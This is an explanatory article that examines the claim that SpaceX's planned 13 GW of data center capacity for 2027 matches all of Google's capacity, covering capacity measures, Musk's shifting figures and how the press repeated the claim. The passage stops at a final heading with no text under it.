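# SpaceX's 2027 compute plan compared with all of Google's data center capacity

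## The claim, and what a gigawatt of data center capacity measures

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, plans to have about 13 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of 2027. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), an article published on November 3, 2026 by the research firm SemiAnalysis, called this roughly equal to all of Google's data center capacity from 1999 to 2026. It put SpaceX's build time at a year and a half. Technology sites soon repeated the comparison, including Tom's Hardware in *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. The comparison is between capacity SpaceX plans to have and Google capacity that mostly already exists.

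A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The industry measures a data center's size mainly by electric power, rather than by floor area or number of machines. Power is often what builders run short of. A site's power capacity also stays the same while the chips inside change every year or two, and outsiders can estimate it. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, the commercial dataset behind the firm's charts, estimates a site's design capacity from satellite images of its roofs, generator yards and cooling plant. How much computing a gigawatt provides depends on the chips.

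### How a rocket company came to own data centers

SpaceX, founded in 2002, earns most of its revenue from rocket launches and from Starlink, its satellite internet service. It acquired its data centers by buying xAI, the company Musk founded in 2023 to build the Grok family of AI models. The purchase took place on February 2, 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Musk already controlled both companies. The public reason for the deal was to build data centers in space, according to Tamsut (2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*), but the sites that SemiAnalysis has found for the 2027 plan are all on the ground.

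xAI brought with it two data center sites called Colossus. The first stands on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus II is a group of buildings in Memphis and in Southaven, just over the state line in Mississippi. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June prospectus for its stock market listing, the company had the first cluster of computers at Colossus running in 122 days and the first at Colossus II in 91. SpaceX sets these times beside an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on bare land. The contrast flatters it somewhat, since Colossus began inside the shell of an existing factory and both counts stop at the first cluster. Still, by June the two sites together supplied about 1 gigawatt of what the company calls compute power.

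SpaceX trains Grok on part of this capacity and rents out much of the rest. On its August 4 earnings call, its first as a public company, SpaceX (2026) reported second-quarter AI revenue of $2.6 billion, including $1.6 billion from new contracts to rent out computing at the Colossus sites. Its customers include Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Musk expected training Grok to take perhaps 10% of the company's computing in future. A gigawatt at Colossus therefore counts as SpaceX's by ownership even when a customer, possibly Google, runs its own models on it. *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026) described SpaceX as a relative newcomer to a business that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have long dominated.

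### Power and energy

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses or supplies energy. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. According to *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026), 1 GW is roughly the steady output of a large nuclear reactor, or the use of about 750,000 average American homes, and the city of Memphis uses around 2 GW at its peak. Thirteen gigawatts is therefore six or seven times Memphis's peak demand.

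Energy, the quantity on an electricity bill, is power multiplied by time. A site that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh), and 1,000 GWh make a terawatt-hour (TWh). There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a constant draw of 1 GW comes to 8.76 TWh a year. Capacity is the most power a site can take or deliver at any moment.

Reports on data centers fairly often confuse power, measured in gigawatts, with energy, measured in gigawatt-hours. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Colossus II is installing 5.9 GWh of batteries, which is a quantity of energy. Leaving losses aside, the batteries could carry a 1 GW load for just under six hours or a 2 GW load for about three, provided they can discharge that fast. Their maximum discharge rate is a separate rating, in gigawatts. Voltage is also different from capacity. On November 29, Musk announced that SpaceX was connecting Colossus II to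 the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's public power company, at "half a megavolt". This was the voltage of the transmission line, 500,000 volts. Musk gave the capacity in his next sentence: "almost a gigawatt of additional power".

### From the power plant to the chip

A data center gets electricity from the public grid, from generators beside the building (on-site generation), or from both. Colossus II started mainly with on-site generation. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, September 2026) reported that dozens of temporary gas turbines were powering the expansion. By December 1, the site was also drawing power from the grid, according to *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (The Nashville Focal, 2026).

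The first place a gigawatt figure can come from is generation. A power plant's nameplate capacity is the sum of its turbines' rated maximum outputs. An owner who depends on such a plant will want more capacity than the site needs, because turbines go out of service for maintenance and gas turbines lose output in hot weather.

The electricity then passes through transformers, which lower its voltage. Capacity measured here, where the site takes in its supply, is called facility power, and it is the most the whole site can draw for all purposes. Some of the electricity runs chillers, pumps, fans and lights. The rest goes to the computers through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that takes over the instant the main supply fails and carries the load until backup generators start. Each of these steps turns a little electricity into waste heat. The backup generators also have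 nameplate ratings, but they duplicate the main supply, so adding their ratings to it counts the same gigawatts twice.

The remaining power reaches the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the computers. The power a data center can deliver to them is its critical IT power, called "critical" because the backup system has to protect this load. SemiAnalysis counts capacity this way in its dataset, so critical IT power is probably the unit for both sides of the Google comparison, although the comparison itself uses only the words "datacenter capacity". An earlier description of SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* lists critical IT power, utility power and annual consumption separately, so the firm's analysts know the difference.

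Inside the rack, power supplies convert the current to the low voltage that chips need. In an AI data center, most of this power goes to AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, network equipment and fans. These machines also have maximum power ratings, and adding them up gives another nameplate figure, for the computers. SpaceX seems to have used "nameplate" in this sense when it told investors in August that it had ended June with 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute". It did not define the phrase on the call, but the June prospectus gives the 1 GW of compute power and then mentions additional power capacity for running the data centers, so both figures probably leave out cooling.

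All of these are maximums. Average load, the mean power the site or its computers draw over a month or a year, is lower. Some chips are idle for lack of data or a customer, some are under repair, and a careful operator keeps a margin below the limit.

One ratio connects the computers' consumption with the site's. It is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility energy ÷ IT energy

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers. At 1.2, the site uses another fifth on top of what the computers use, for cooling and losses. SpaceX's prospectus defines PUE slightly differently, using power instead of energy. On hot afternoons, when cooling needs the most power, this ratio may be well above the yearly average. A builder has to size the supply for those afternoons, so multiplying critical IT power by a yearly PUE slightly underestimates the supply needed, but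 the result is close enough for comparing companies.

### One site, several figures

Take a site with 1 GW of critical IT power and a PUE of 1.2. With every computer at full draw it needs

1 GW × 1.2 = 1.2 GW

of supply. Now suppose that the computers run at 70% of the maximum on average. (The 70% is an assumption; SpaceX has published no such figure for Colossus.) Over a year the computers use

1 GW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours = 6,132 GWh, or about 6.1 TWh,

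and the site as a whole uses

6.1 TWh × 1.2 = about 7.4 TWh.

The difference, about 1.2 TWh, goes to cooling and electrical losses. If the owner also builds a gas plant to supply the site and allows a quarter extra for breakdowns and hot weather, the plant's nameplate comes to 1.5 GW. All of the following are then true of the same place:

| What is counted | Where | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, nameplate | At the turbines | 1.5 GW |
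| Facility power | Where the site takes in its supply | 1.2 GW |
| Critical IT power | At the racks | 1.0 GW |
| Average facility load | Where the site takes in its supply, over a year | 0.84 GW |
| Average IT load | At the racks, over a year | 0.70 GW |

The largest figure is more than twice the smallest. A company can truthfully quote the top row to impress investors or the fourth row to reassure neighbors.

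Working backwards from electricity use to capacity is harder because it requires a guess about the load. Suppose a company publishes only its yearly electricity use, and it is 7.4 TWh. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives an average draw of 0.84 GW. With a PUE of 1.2 and computers that run at 80% of their maximum power, the site has about 0.9 GW of critical IT power. If they run at 60%, it has nearly 1.2 GW, about a third more.

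Published figures for Colossus's capacity vary. SpaceX gave about 1 GW in its June prospectus and 1.4 GW for the end of that month. In September, *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 1.29 GW of IT load at the Memphis campus, with 670,000 accelerators (about 1.9 kilowatts each, including a share of the other equipment in the racks). This estimate is second-hand and comes from an outsider's model, but it is reasonably close to SpaceX's 1.4 GW. The gap of about 0.1 GW could come from using different dates, drawing the campus boundaries differently, or comparing a rating with an estimate.

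The TVA grid connection of "almost a gigawatt" can't be added directly to the 1.4 GW of computers, because it supplies the whole site, including cooling. At a PUE of 1.2, it could power at most about 0.8 GW of computers, and fewer new ones if SpaceX also uses it to replace some of the temporary turbines.

The choice of measure makes a larger difference for the 13 GW figure. If it is critical IT power, the sites need a supply of about 15.6 GW at a PUE of 1.2. If it is facility power, the computers get about 10.8 GW at the same PUE. The 2.2 GW difference between 10.8 and 13 GW is about as much computing as SpaceX expects to have in total at the end of 2026. The company uses more than one measure. In August, Musk said that its compute at the end of 2027 might be closer to 10 GW than to 5 GW, and on the same call he gave a tentative target of 20 GW for power and cooling.

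### Announced, under construction, powered, running

The meaning of a gigawatt figure also depends on how far along the site is. An announced gigawatt may exist only as a statement on an earnings call. If a site is under construction, crews have broken ground, but it could be anything from a graded field to a nearly finished hall. A powered site has live transformers and working cooling, so it could run computers, but it does no computing until the chips are installed and switched on.

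SemiAnalysis divides the same process into five stages for its dataset and uses different evidence for each. County property records and permits show that someone is assembling land. Satellite images show grading, foundations and steel, then the building's shell and cooling equipment. Utility filings and public records requests show when a substation goes live. For the last stage, live IT load, SemiAnalysis checks power draw against accelerator shipments. A company can announce a site at any stage, even before it owns the land, and SemiAnalysis says it often measures a site long before the owner announces it.

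The November article gives figures for several of these stages in a single paragraph. SpaceX estimated about 13 GW. SemiAnalysis had identified specific sites for more than 9 GW of that, and 3.6 GW was under construction. None of this capacity was running, and SpaceX's most recent figure for installed computers was 1.4 GW at the end of June.

A data center can also have more powered capacity than running chips. A hall with 1 GW of critical IT power and half its racks empty has 0.5 GW of computing. SpaceX plans to have such a gap. Musk told analysts in August that the company wants far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than its GPUs need. The reasoning is that chips cost much more than everything around them, so it is better to have a powered, cooled hall sit empty than to have chips sit idle. If that works, SpaceX's powered capacity will exceed its running computing capacity for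 as long as it keeps building, and a photograph of a finished substation will be little help in estimating how many chips are running.

The last distinction is between an installed total, which is everything in place on a given date, and added capacity, which is what came into service during a given period. SpaceX had 0.4 GW of nameplate compute in mid-2025, 1 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.4 GW at the end of the second. It therefore added about 0.4 GW in that quarter and 1 GW over the year. Because SpaceX added most of its capacity within that year, its installed total and the year's additions are close and easy to confuse.

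The comparison with Google makes it easy to confuse added capacity with total capacity. "In just 1.5 years" sounds like capacity SpaceX will add, while everything Google built from 1999 to 2026 is close to its installed total. The match isn't exact, because Google has closed or refitted some data centers and so has built more than it has now. SpaceX expects to finish 2026 with a little over 2 GW of compute. If it then adds 13 GW during 2027, it will end that year with about 15 GW. If 13 GW is the planned total for the end of 2027, it needs to add about 11 GW.

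## Who made the comparison, and who doubts it

The comparison with Google began in a sentence near the top of the November 3 SemiAnalysis article. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that building 13 GW would be the most data center capacity any company had ever built in such a time, and "roughly equivalent" to everything Google had built from 1999 to 2026, "in just 1.5 years". They added, "We think it's possible". The record claim is safer, since it could hold even if Google's total turned out to be 20 GW. The comparison depends on an estimate of Google's capacity, which the sentence does not include.

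*SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), published on August 7, three days after SpaceX's earnings call, argued that Musk's target for the coming year was "real" and that the company was on track for about 10 GW by the end of 2027. Plenty of people told the firm behind the paper that this was impossible, and the comparison was a reply to them. By November SpaceX had raised its estimate to 13 GW, which the firm called "possible", a slightly weaker word than "real".

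SemiAnalysis had used the same kind of comparison two weeks earlier. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) wrote in *Datacenters 2027* that a single year's construction would match essentially everything in place worldwide through 2024, to convey the size of the firm's global forecast. The line about Google was probably also meant to help readers picture a very large number, but the press treated it as a finding.

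### How the wording changed

Hsiao (2026) covered the SemiAnalysis article within a day for DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, in *SpaceX is reportedly building AI data centers faster than anyone*. Hsiao led with the speed of construction, credited SemiAnalysis, and kept the firm's hedge that SpaceX "may now be" the fastest data center builder in the world.

On November 5, Tom's Hardware changed the wording much more. In its headline, "roughly equivalent" became "more", Google's capacity became its "entire lifetime capacity", and data center capacity became data center "compute". The headline also called the target "realistic". The article itself said "as much" and described the plan as doable "if the stars align". The headline therefore made a stronger claim than the article about both the size of the plan and its chances. Tom's Hardware also described the total as 10 GW of new capacity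 added to an "existing 3 GW", although SpaceX's latest published figure for installed computers was 1.4 GW.

The same article credited the analysis to "Semiaccurate". SemiAccurate is a chip industry news site that has no connection with SemiAnalysis and did not write the analysis. Within hours, ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian story based on the Tom's Hardware report, repeated the wrong name in a link to the SemiAnalysis page. It also left out Google and said the sites under observation could hold "up to" 9 GW, where SemiAnalysis had written more than 9 GW. The wrong name does not affect the numbers, but it could lead a reader to believe that two research firms had independently reached the same conclusion.

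The most careful version appeared on November 8 in La Nouvelle Tribune, a newspaper in Benin. Noude (2026), in *Centres de données*, wrote that SpaceX "could" build the equivalent of Google's capacity and noted that the 13 GW figure was a projection, not capacity in service. Noude still repeated the sum of 10 and 3 GW and attributed the 3 GW to sites that SpaceX inherited when it bought xAI. SpaceX did inherit those sites, but they had only about 1 GW of computers at the time.

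Nearly three weeks later, Hawkins (2026) made three different claims in *SpaceX Might Build More AI Compute In 18 Months Than Google Has*, an article for the technology site BGR. The headline compares "AI compute". The text compares data center capacity and has SpaceX building "as much" as Google did. The summary that BGR supplies to search engines has SpaceX intending to build "more data centers than Google". Google's AI computing is only part of its data center capacity, because its data centers also run Search, YouTube and Gmail, and the number of buildings is a poor guide to either. Hawkins credited the estimate to unnamed "analysts" and traced the 13 GW total to SpaceX's earnings call for the third quarter.

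| Date | Version | SpaceX relative to Google | What it compares | Whom it credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 3 | Knuhtsen and colleagues | "roughly equivalent" | Data center capacity | Their own dataset |
| November 5 | Tom's Hardware, headline | "more" | Data center compute | "analysts" |
| November 5 | Tom's Hardware, text | "as much" | Data center capacity | "Semiaccurate" |
| November 8 | Noude | Comparable | Capacity in gigawatts | SemiAnalysis |
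| November 26 | Hawkins, headline | "More" | AI compute | Nobody |
| November 26 | Hawkins, text | "as much" | Data center capacity | "analysts" |

The claim changed from "roughly equivalent" to "more" twice, both times in a headline that the text underneath did not support. The period also shifted. A year and a half ending in December 2027 would have started around July 2026, about four months before SemiAnalysis published. In its summary, BGR promised the result "within the next year and a half". Counted from November 26, that runs to late May 2028, five months past SpaceX's target.

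All these writers relied on the same SemiAnalysis article, so their repetition of the comparison is not additional evidence for it. The comparison is only as reliable as SemiAnalysis's estimate of Google's capacity.

### What SemiAnalysis sells

SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter that is partly free and partly for paying subscribers. The articles from August, October and November all break off at a paywall. The firm's larger products are datasets, which it calls models and advertises on its website beside its latest articles. One tracks data centers, and another, on energy, lists the gas turbines, engines and fuel cells available each quarter from more than 30 suppliers. Others cover AI chips, the revenue and cost of running AI models, and how companies, including SpaceX, pay for all this. The firm also does custom research and offers a simulator of how fast AI models run on different chips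 only to consulting clients. Its customers include companies that build data centers and investors who back them.

The November article also advertises these products. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the firm told its data center subscribers on June 23, six weeks before Musk spoke about 2027, that suppliers were discussing an extra order of 5 to 10 GW. They say the firm also told subscribers about more than 2 GW of new sites on September 14, before any of the halls had started going up. If their description of the notes is accurate, the notes count in the firm's favor. But only subscribers received them, and the firm chose which ones to mention.

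The firm behind the estimate gains from attention, and a claim that a rocket company will outbuild Google attracts plenty of it. But the firm also loses customers if builders and investors act on its forecasts and the forecasts turn out wrong. It does publish bad news, such as a delay at an Oracle site in New Mexico that it reported to clients in April. Its commercial interest is a reason for some caution about the estimate, but hardly a reason to dismiss it.

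A bigger difficulty is that outsiders cannot check the Google figure, which is the part of the comparison that most needs checking. SemiAnalysis noted beneath a chart in a September 2025 article on Colossus II that data for Google, and exact figures generally, were "available in model", meaning that it sells them to customers.

### The case that SpaceX can do it

In the firm's August article, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argued that SpaceX can offer a large block of computing three to five months ahead of delivery, which nobody else can match. They said customers desperate for computing will pay extra to get it early, so SpaceX can charge $30 million to $50 million a year for each megawatt. They expected Microsoft to become the largest customer and thought it realistic that the company would rent 3 GW at the top price, an idea they admitted "sounds insane". They also expected Nvidia to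 finance the chips, which would lower the cash SpaceX needs at the start.

They wrote that at these prices SpaceX earns back its construction costs in less than a year, but by their own figures it would take between 12 and 20 months, even before SpaceX pays for electricity and staff. They put the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, and a gigawatt brings in $30 billion a year at the bottom price and $50 billion at the top. That would still be a very profitable business, though SpaceX would need outside money for longer than they suggest, while building several sites at once.

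Knuhtsen and colleagues acknowledged that building more than 10 GW in a year would be hard, writing that it "will be a different story" from building Colossus. SpaceX would have to search the whole country for land with simple permitting and access to gas. By November, with sites identified for most of the 13 GW, they believed that SpaceX might be building faster than even its Chinese counterparts. Musk was "highly confident" in October that SpaceX could build 10 GW in 2027 alone, Tom's Hardware reported.

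### Doubts about the forecasts

Much of what is known about the opposing view comes from SemiAnalysis itself. In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues mentioned "a lot of pushback" against the August article without naming the critics or giving their reasons. The criticism is hard to judge because it could have come from an engineer who had studied the supply of transformers or from a stranger on social media.

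The only critic SemiAnalysis named was Brad Gerstner, who runs the technology investment firm Altimeter, and his comments were about global capacity. He showed SemiAnalysis's data on the All-In Podcast in the weeks before October 19. SemiAnalysis was then forecasting that the world would add 43 GW of data center capacity in 2027. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Gerstner called this too aggressive and expected only about 25 GW, based on a "hunch". They replied in an article that opened with a complaint about "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) and gave a higher forecast of 50 GW.

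Gerstner's number still affects how plausible SpaceX's plan looks. If SpaceX added 10 GW in a year when the world added 25 GW, it would account for 40% of the total. If the world added 50 GW, its share would be 20%. Anyone who shares Gerstner's hunch has to doubt SpaceX's plan or expect the established builders to add remarkably little capacity that year.

SemiAnalysis had much better evidence in this exchange. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues pointed to 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, all due in 2027, with a combined capacity of more than 24 GW. Most were over half finished and already had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. These sites alone would nearly reach Gerstner's figure, and the firm was tracking several hundred others at a similar stage. It conceded that workers fail to turn up, suppliers deliver late and money is hard to raise, but said its forecast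 already allowed for these problems.

The two sides may have been counting slightly different things. The firm counts data centers as they become ready, and working chips come later, as SemiAnalysis noted in its 2025 article on Colossus II. In its October article, SemiAnalysis wrote that memory and processors could be the main shortage in 2027 and 2028. If Gerstner meant running computers, 25 GW is easier to defend. He was sharing a hunch on a podcast and did not define what he was counting, so the question remains open.

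In September, The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* raised a more specific doubt about SpaceX. Musk had put a new team of rocket engineers in charge of the data centers, and The Information reported that their approach was very different from the "move fast" style that had produced the first Colossus. The optimistic case relies heavily on SpaceX's past speed, which is weaker evidence about 2027 if the people who achieved it no longer run the work. But SpaceX raised its estimate to 13 GW after the change of management, and by November SemiAnalysis counted 3.6 GW under construction. Either the new team's methods have not slowed the work much, or the company set its target without accounting for them.

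### Doubts about the measure

A reader could also accept the whole construction schedule and still object to the comparison. Noude pointed out that a gigawatt measures the electrical power a site can take in, not the amount of calculation it performs. Noude raised this as a caution for readers and did not reject the comparison. The objection is better understood as one that anyone might make than as the position of an organized group of critics.

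The research group Epoch AI has applied the same reasoning in *Largest AI Data Center*, a chart of record-holding sites. Its notes explain that Epoch AI ranks the sites by computing capacity because this is "more relevant to AI capabilities" than power. The unit is the H100 equivalent, which expresses a site's chips as a number of Nvidia H100 GPUs. Epoch AI put Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, in the lead in August 2024 with 80,000 H100 equivalents, and the first Colossus ahead three weeks later with 100,000. Epoch AI published the chart in June, months before the SemiAnalysis article, so it does not address the 13 GW figure, but it shows that SpaceX and Google can be compared by computing capacity, at least for single sites.

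Noude raised a second difficulty, about Google's capacity. Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not publish its data center capacity in megawatts, so the comparison relies solely on SemiAnalysis's estimate. Even SpaceX finishing on time would not establish that 13 GW matches Google's total.

The two companies' capacity also overlaps a little. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 to use about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, Noude reported. Epoch AI's estimate for Memphis implies 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator, so these chips need about 0.2 GW, far too little to overturn the comparison.

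SemiAnalysis and Gerstner disagree about how much anyone can build in a year, and The Information's report raises the same question about SpaceX's new managers. Noude cautions about the size of Google's total and the use of gigawatts as the measure. SemiAnalysis also wrote of 13 GW "in 2027", while Tom's Hardware, Noude and Hawkins all counted 10 GW of new capacity on top of 3 GW, a disagreement that none of the writers remarked on.

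## Which SpaceX figure is being compared

On two earnings calls eleven weeks apart, Musk gave four figures for SpaceX's capacity in 2027: 10, 13, 15 and 20 GW. They differ in whether they count computers or the power and cooling equipment behind them, and in whether they are year-end totals or additions during the year. SemiAnalysis used 13 GW in its comparison with Google and wrote "~13GW in 2027". This could mean a total or an addition, and the two readings differ by about 3 GW.

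### How SpaceX counts compute

Each quarter SpaceX publishes a figure it calls nameplate compute. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), takes the definition from the company's second-quarter filing. SpaceX multiplies the number of GPUs installed at the end of the quarter by their all-in power draw, which excludes cooling, power losses and the rest of the site's consumption. For example, 700,000 GPUs drawing 2 kilowatts each, including a share of the other equipment in the rack, would give a nameplate compute of 1.4 GW.

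The 13 GW therefore excludes cooling if Musk used "compute" in the company's usual sense. He almost certainly did, because he got 13 GW by adding to a forecast in the same series.

Nameplate compute is close to critical IT power, the measure in SemiAnalysis's dataset, but the two can differ because critical IT power depends on how much power a building can deliver, while nameplate compute depends on the chips SpaceX has installed there. Nameplate compute is also specific to SpaceX and isn't part of its audited accounts, so it works best for tracking the company from one quarter to the next.

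### The August call

On August 4, Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, reported 1.4 GW of nameplate compute at the end of June and forecast more than 2 GW by the end of 2026. According to the edited transcript that SpaceX published, Musk expected "cumulative compute online" at the end of 2027 to be several times higher, perhaps "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5 gigawatts of compute". "Cumulative" means that this figure is a total, and "closer to 10", taken literally, means anything above 7.5 GW.

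Three days later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that Musk "conservatively" aimed to add 6 to 8 GW during 2027 and might add well over 10 GW. Neither the word "conservatively" nor the 6 to 8 GW range is in SpaceX's transcript, but the range fits what Musk said, since adding 6 to 8 GW to 2 GW makes a total of 8 to 10 GW.

The two larger figures came up later in the call, when Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked how confident Musk was of getting the permits, chips and turbines for 10 GW of nameplate compute. Musk replied with a figure for power, saying SpaceX's "tentative target" was to have 20 GW online "at the power and cooling level" by the end of 2027. But he added, "Now I don't think we're going to achieve 20 GW". The company wanted a series of projects that would add up to 20 GW, knowing that some would run late. If a quarter of them did, Musk said, it would still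 have close to 15 GW "at the power plant level".

Musk's forecast in August was 15 GW, while 20 GW was the combined size of the projects he wanted under way, and neither figure referred to computers. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* made the same distinction between the two figures and called the 20 GW aspirational.

### The October call

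SpaceX had 1.7 GW of nameplate compute at the end of September, only 0.3 GW more than in June. Musk still raised his forecasts on October 20. Cape Fear Advisors quoted him as "highly confident of 10 gigawatts incremental" in 2027. He also said he would be "surprised if we brought on less than 13 gigawatts" before 2028.

The second remark is ambiguous on its own, because "brought on" could refer to new capacity alone, but the context makes it clear. In 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese financial site's translation of the executives' remarks, Musk says the 10 GW would be added to the roughly 3 GW that SpaceX expected to have at the end of 2026, and then gives the total as 13 GW.

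The 13 GW total is approximate, because Musk also said that the 2026 year-end figure might fall anywhere between 2.5 and 3 GW. If SpaceX starts 2027 with 2.5 GW and adds exactly the 10 GW he was confident of, it will finish the year with 12.5 GW, half a gigawatt below the level that would surprise him. "About 13 GW" is a fair summary, but treating it as a minimum assumes that SpaceX reaches 3 GW by the end of 2026 or adds slightly more than 10 GW in 2027.

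The published transcripts disagree on an intermediate figure, the nameplate compute Johnsen expected at the end of October. Of the three transcripts that Cape Fear Advisors compared, two give 2.2 GW and one gives nearly 2 GW. The difference matters little for 2027, and both figures are well short of 3 GW.

Musk also gave a number of chips, which makes it possible to check the forecast for the end of 2026. He expected SpaceX to bring about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips online in each remaining month of the year. Cape Fear Advisors assumed that each chip, with its share of other equipment, draws between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, so 200,000 of them come to between 0.28 and 0.4 GW. Three such months on top of September's 1.7 GW give

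1.7 GW + 3 × (0.28 to 0.4 GW) = about 2.5 to 2.9 GW,

which is almost exactly Musk's range.

The same check does not work for 2027. Musk said SpaceX would keep up this pace in 2027, mostly with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Twelve months at 200,000 chips a month is 2.4 million chips. To make up 10 GW, each would have to draw about 4.2 kilowatts, more than twice the top of the range for the GB300. Rubin chips draw more power, which may close part of the gap, but SpaceX would have to install chips considerably faster than it planned to in late 2026 to close the rest.

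In October, Musk gave two other figures, both above 13 GW. He said SpaceX planned to add 20 GW of power, cooling and related equipment during 2027, which he called difficult but not impossible. He also said the chance of the company having more than 20 GW of compute online that year was small but no longer zero.

In August, 20 GW was the total that SpaceX wanted to have in place by the end of 2027, but by October it was the amount SpaceX wanted to add during that year, on top of what it already had. Readers who see "20 GW of power and cooling" in reports of both calls could easily miss that Musk had raised the target by several gigawatts.

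| Date of call | Figure | What it counts | Total or addition | How firmly Musk put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 4 | Over 2 GW | Compute | Total, end of 2026 | Expected |
| August 4 | Closer to 10 GW than 5 GW | Compute | Total, end of 2027 | "may" |
| August 4 | 20 GW | Power and cooling | Total, end of 2027 | "tentative target", which he did not expect to meet |
| August 4 | Close to 15 GW | Power plants | Total, end of 2027 | Expected after delays |
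| October 20 | 2.5 to 3 GW | Compute | Total, end of 2026 | Expected |
| October 20 | 10 GW | Compute | Addition during 2027 | "highly confident" |
| October 20 | 13 GW | Compute | Total, end of 2027 | "surprised" by less |
| October 20 | 20 GW | Power and cooling | Addition during 2027 | Planned, but difficult |
| October 20 | Over 20 GW | Compute | Total, 2027 | "a small possibility" |

All the 2027 compute figures are for data centers on the ground. SpaceX also plans to start launching satellites that carry AI computers in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) specifies that the 10 GW is land-based.

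Musk's confidence also does not commit the company. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period ending September 30, lists future nameplate compute among its forward-looking statements. The company warns investors that such statements "are not guarantees" and that its ability to obtain enough power and GPUs is uncertain.

### A total of 13 GW, or 13 GW more

Musk's October remarks suggest that the figure being compared is SpaceX's total capacity, as do most later accounts. BGR reported that SpaceX would have 13 GW at the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware also reached 13 GW, by adding 10 GW to an "existing" 3 GW, but 3 GW was the top of SpaceX's forecast for the end of December, and the company had about 2 GW when the article appeared. Cape Fear Advisors based its cost estimate for the plan on 10 to 10.5 GW of additions in 2027.

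SemiAnalysis's wording is the only reason to consider the other reading. "~13GW in 2027" could mean that SpaceX will bring 13 GW into service during that year. The firm's August article, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, seems to use its figure in both senses. In it, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put SpaceX on track for "about 10GW by year-end 2027", which reads most naturally as a total. They later asked whether SpaceX could build more than 10 GW "in just a single year", starting from 2 GW, which would be an addition. The difference between the two was about 2 GW at the time.

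In November the firm presented the 13 GW as SpaceX's own estimate. Musk's estimate of 13 GW was a total, so the phrase is probably shorthand for "13 GW by the end of 2027". Adding 13 GW would bring SpaceX to between 15.5 and 16 GW, or about 15 GW based on the lower forecast that the company gave in August for the end of 2026. Musk did not forecast a total that high, though he gave even 20 GW a small chance.

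In a third possible reading, the 13 GW is everything SpaceX adds in the 18 months from mid-2026, which would make the total 14.4 GW. Nobody has given that total, but a reader would calculate it from the statement that SpaceX will build 13 GW in 18 months.

| Meaning of "13 GW" | Added in 2027 | Added from mid-2026 to end of 2027 | Total at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2027 | 10–10.5 GW | 11.6 GW | 13 GW |
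| Added over the 18 months | 11.4–11.9 GW | 13 GW | 14.4 GW |
| Added during 2027 | 13 GW | 14.1–14.6 GW | 15.5–16 GW |

### "In just 1.5 years"

SemiAnalysis wrote that SpaceX would match Google's capacity "in just 1.5 years". If 13 GW is a total, SpaceX will not build all of it in that time. It already had 1.4 GW in the middle of 2026, so the addition is

13 GW − 1.4 GW = 11.6 GW.

The 11.6 GW figure is 89% of the 13 GW total. An error of a tenth is tolerable in a comparison that SemiAnalysis itself described as rough, and it is probably smaller than the uncertainty about Google's capacity. Still, the sentence uses 13 GW both as a total to compare with Google's, which is correct, and as a measure of building speed, which should be 11.6 GW.

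The period of a year and a half also averages over very different rates of growth:

| Period | Added | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.7 GW, reported |
| October to December 2026 | 0.8–1.3 GW | 2.5–3 GW, forecast |
| January to December 2027 | 10–10.5 GW | 13 GW, forecast |

SpaceX added 0.1 GW a month in the first of these periods, but it would have to add more than 0.8 GW a month throughout 2027. Roughly nine-tenths of the growth planned for the year and a half falls in the last twelve months, so "10 GW in one year" would describe the plan more accurately than "13 GW in 1.5 years". It is also the more demanding claim.

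The phrase "1.5 years" also weakly supports reading 13 GW as a total rather than as the amount added during 2027 alone, because a calendar year has only twelve months. The support is weak because the phrase might refer to construction time. A data center that opens in late 2027 may have been under construction since the middle of 2026, and a writer could reasonably say that SpaceX built it in a year and a half.

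### Why SpaceX wants more power than its computers need

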